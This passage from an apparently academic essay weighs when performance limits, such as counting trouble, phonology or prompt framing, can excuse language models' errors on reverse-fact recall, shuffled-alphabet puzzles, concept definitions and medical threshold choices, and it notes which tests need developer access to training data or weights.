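The stopping point is incomplete because Calderon and colleagues have a rule for deciding that a model never stored a fact, but no similar rule for a fact that the model can complete in its passage but never recalls, even with thinking. About one fact in nine is in this category for the strongest models, and blaming performance for these failures does not yet meet the second condition. Weak belief is also a serious rival explanation for the failures that thinking corrects, so we can conclude only that the model had the information and failed to retrieve it, not that it held a strong belief.

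Difficulty with counting can excuse GPT-4's wrong answers on the shuffled-alphabet puzzles if the claim is that it could find the rule, but not if the claim is that it could solve the puzzles without help. The code it used for counting could not have supplied the rule. People who solve the puzzles look back at the printed alphabet, so letting the model use a tool to keep its place does not hold it to a lower standard. The counting explanation would be stronger if the wrong answers turned out to be near misses.

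Blaming performance is least convincing for the misapplied definitions. Trouble with sounds might excuse the bad rhymes, but nobody has named a factor that covers the other concepts, so we have no factor to remove and no way to predict the next error. People who make this excuse also treat success and failure unequally, because they explain away the errors but accept a correct definition as proof of understanding without asking whether the model had only memorized it. If a student defined a concept perfectly and then misclassified more than a quarter of the examples, her teacher would conclude that she only partly understood it. The same conclusion seems right for the models until someone finds an obstacle that explains their errors.

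Framing effects are different because researchers can estimate how much each wording shifts a model's threshold and use that estimate to predict its choices about new patients. Changing the wording doesn't tell the model who is ill, so the third condition is easy to meet. People also hesitate to bet, so the excuse applies to them equally.

The second condition is harder. Weak models often miss the threshold even when the prompt states it, so removing the bet makes their answers more consistent but not always right. Smolin and Wilder suggest that less capable models can have degrees of belief that they don't hold as probabilities. This fits models whose choices change in an orderly way with the wording. The weakest models' choices follow the estimated belief only loosely, so one could as easily say that these models have hardly any belief about the patient.

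### What outsiders cannot check

Most of this testing needs only a model's answers. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of a full set of tests on a frontier model at about $500. But some conditions require access that only developers have.

For reverse questions, researchers use the order of the Wikipedia article as a proxy for the order in which the model saw the fact in training. Other documents may have stated the fact the other way round, and only a search of the training data would show this. The same search would show whether the model had already seen a definition, a puzzle or a story, which matters for judging its successes. Researchers can do this for the few models whose developers publish their data, such as OLMo 2. For other models, they can test with invented material or very recent facts, though success on these is weak evidence of whether the model memorized something else.

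Access to weights matters when the supposed obstacle is inside the network. For example, the pattern of errors can suggest that the ordinary alphabet interferes with the shuffled one, but confirming this would require finding the two competing processes and turning one off. Weights would also help show whether thinking retrieves a stored fact or works it out from others. A developer can check such claims about its own model, but an outsider who blames an internal process she cannot observe has not met the first condition, however plausible the process, and should describe it as a hypothesis.
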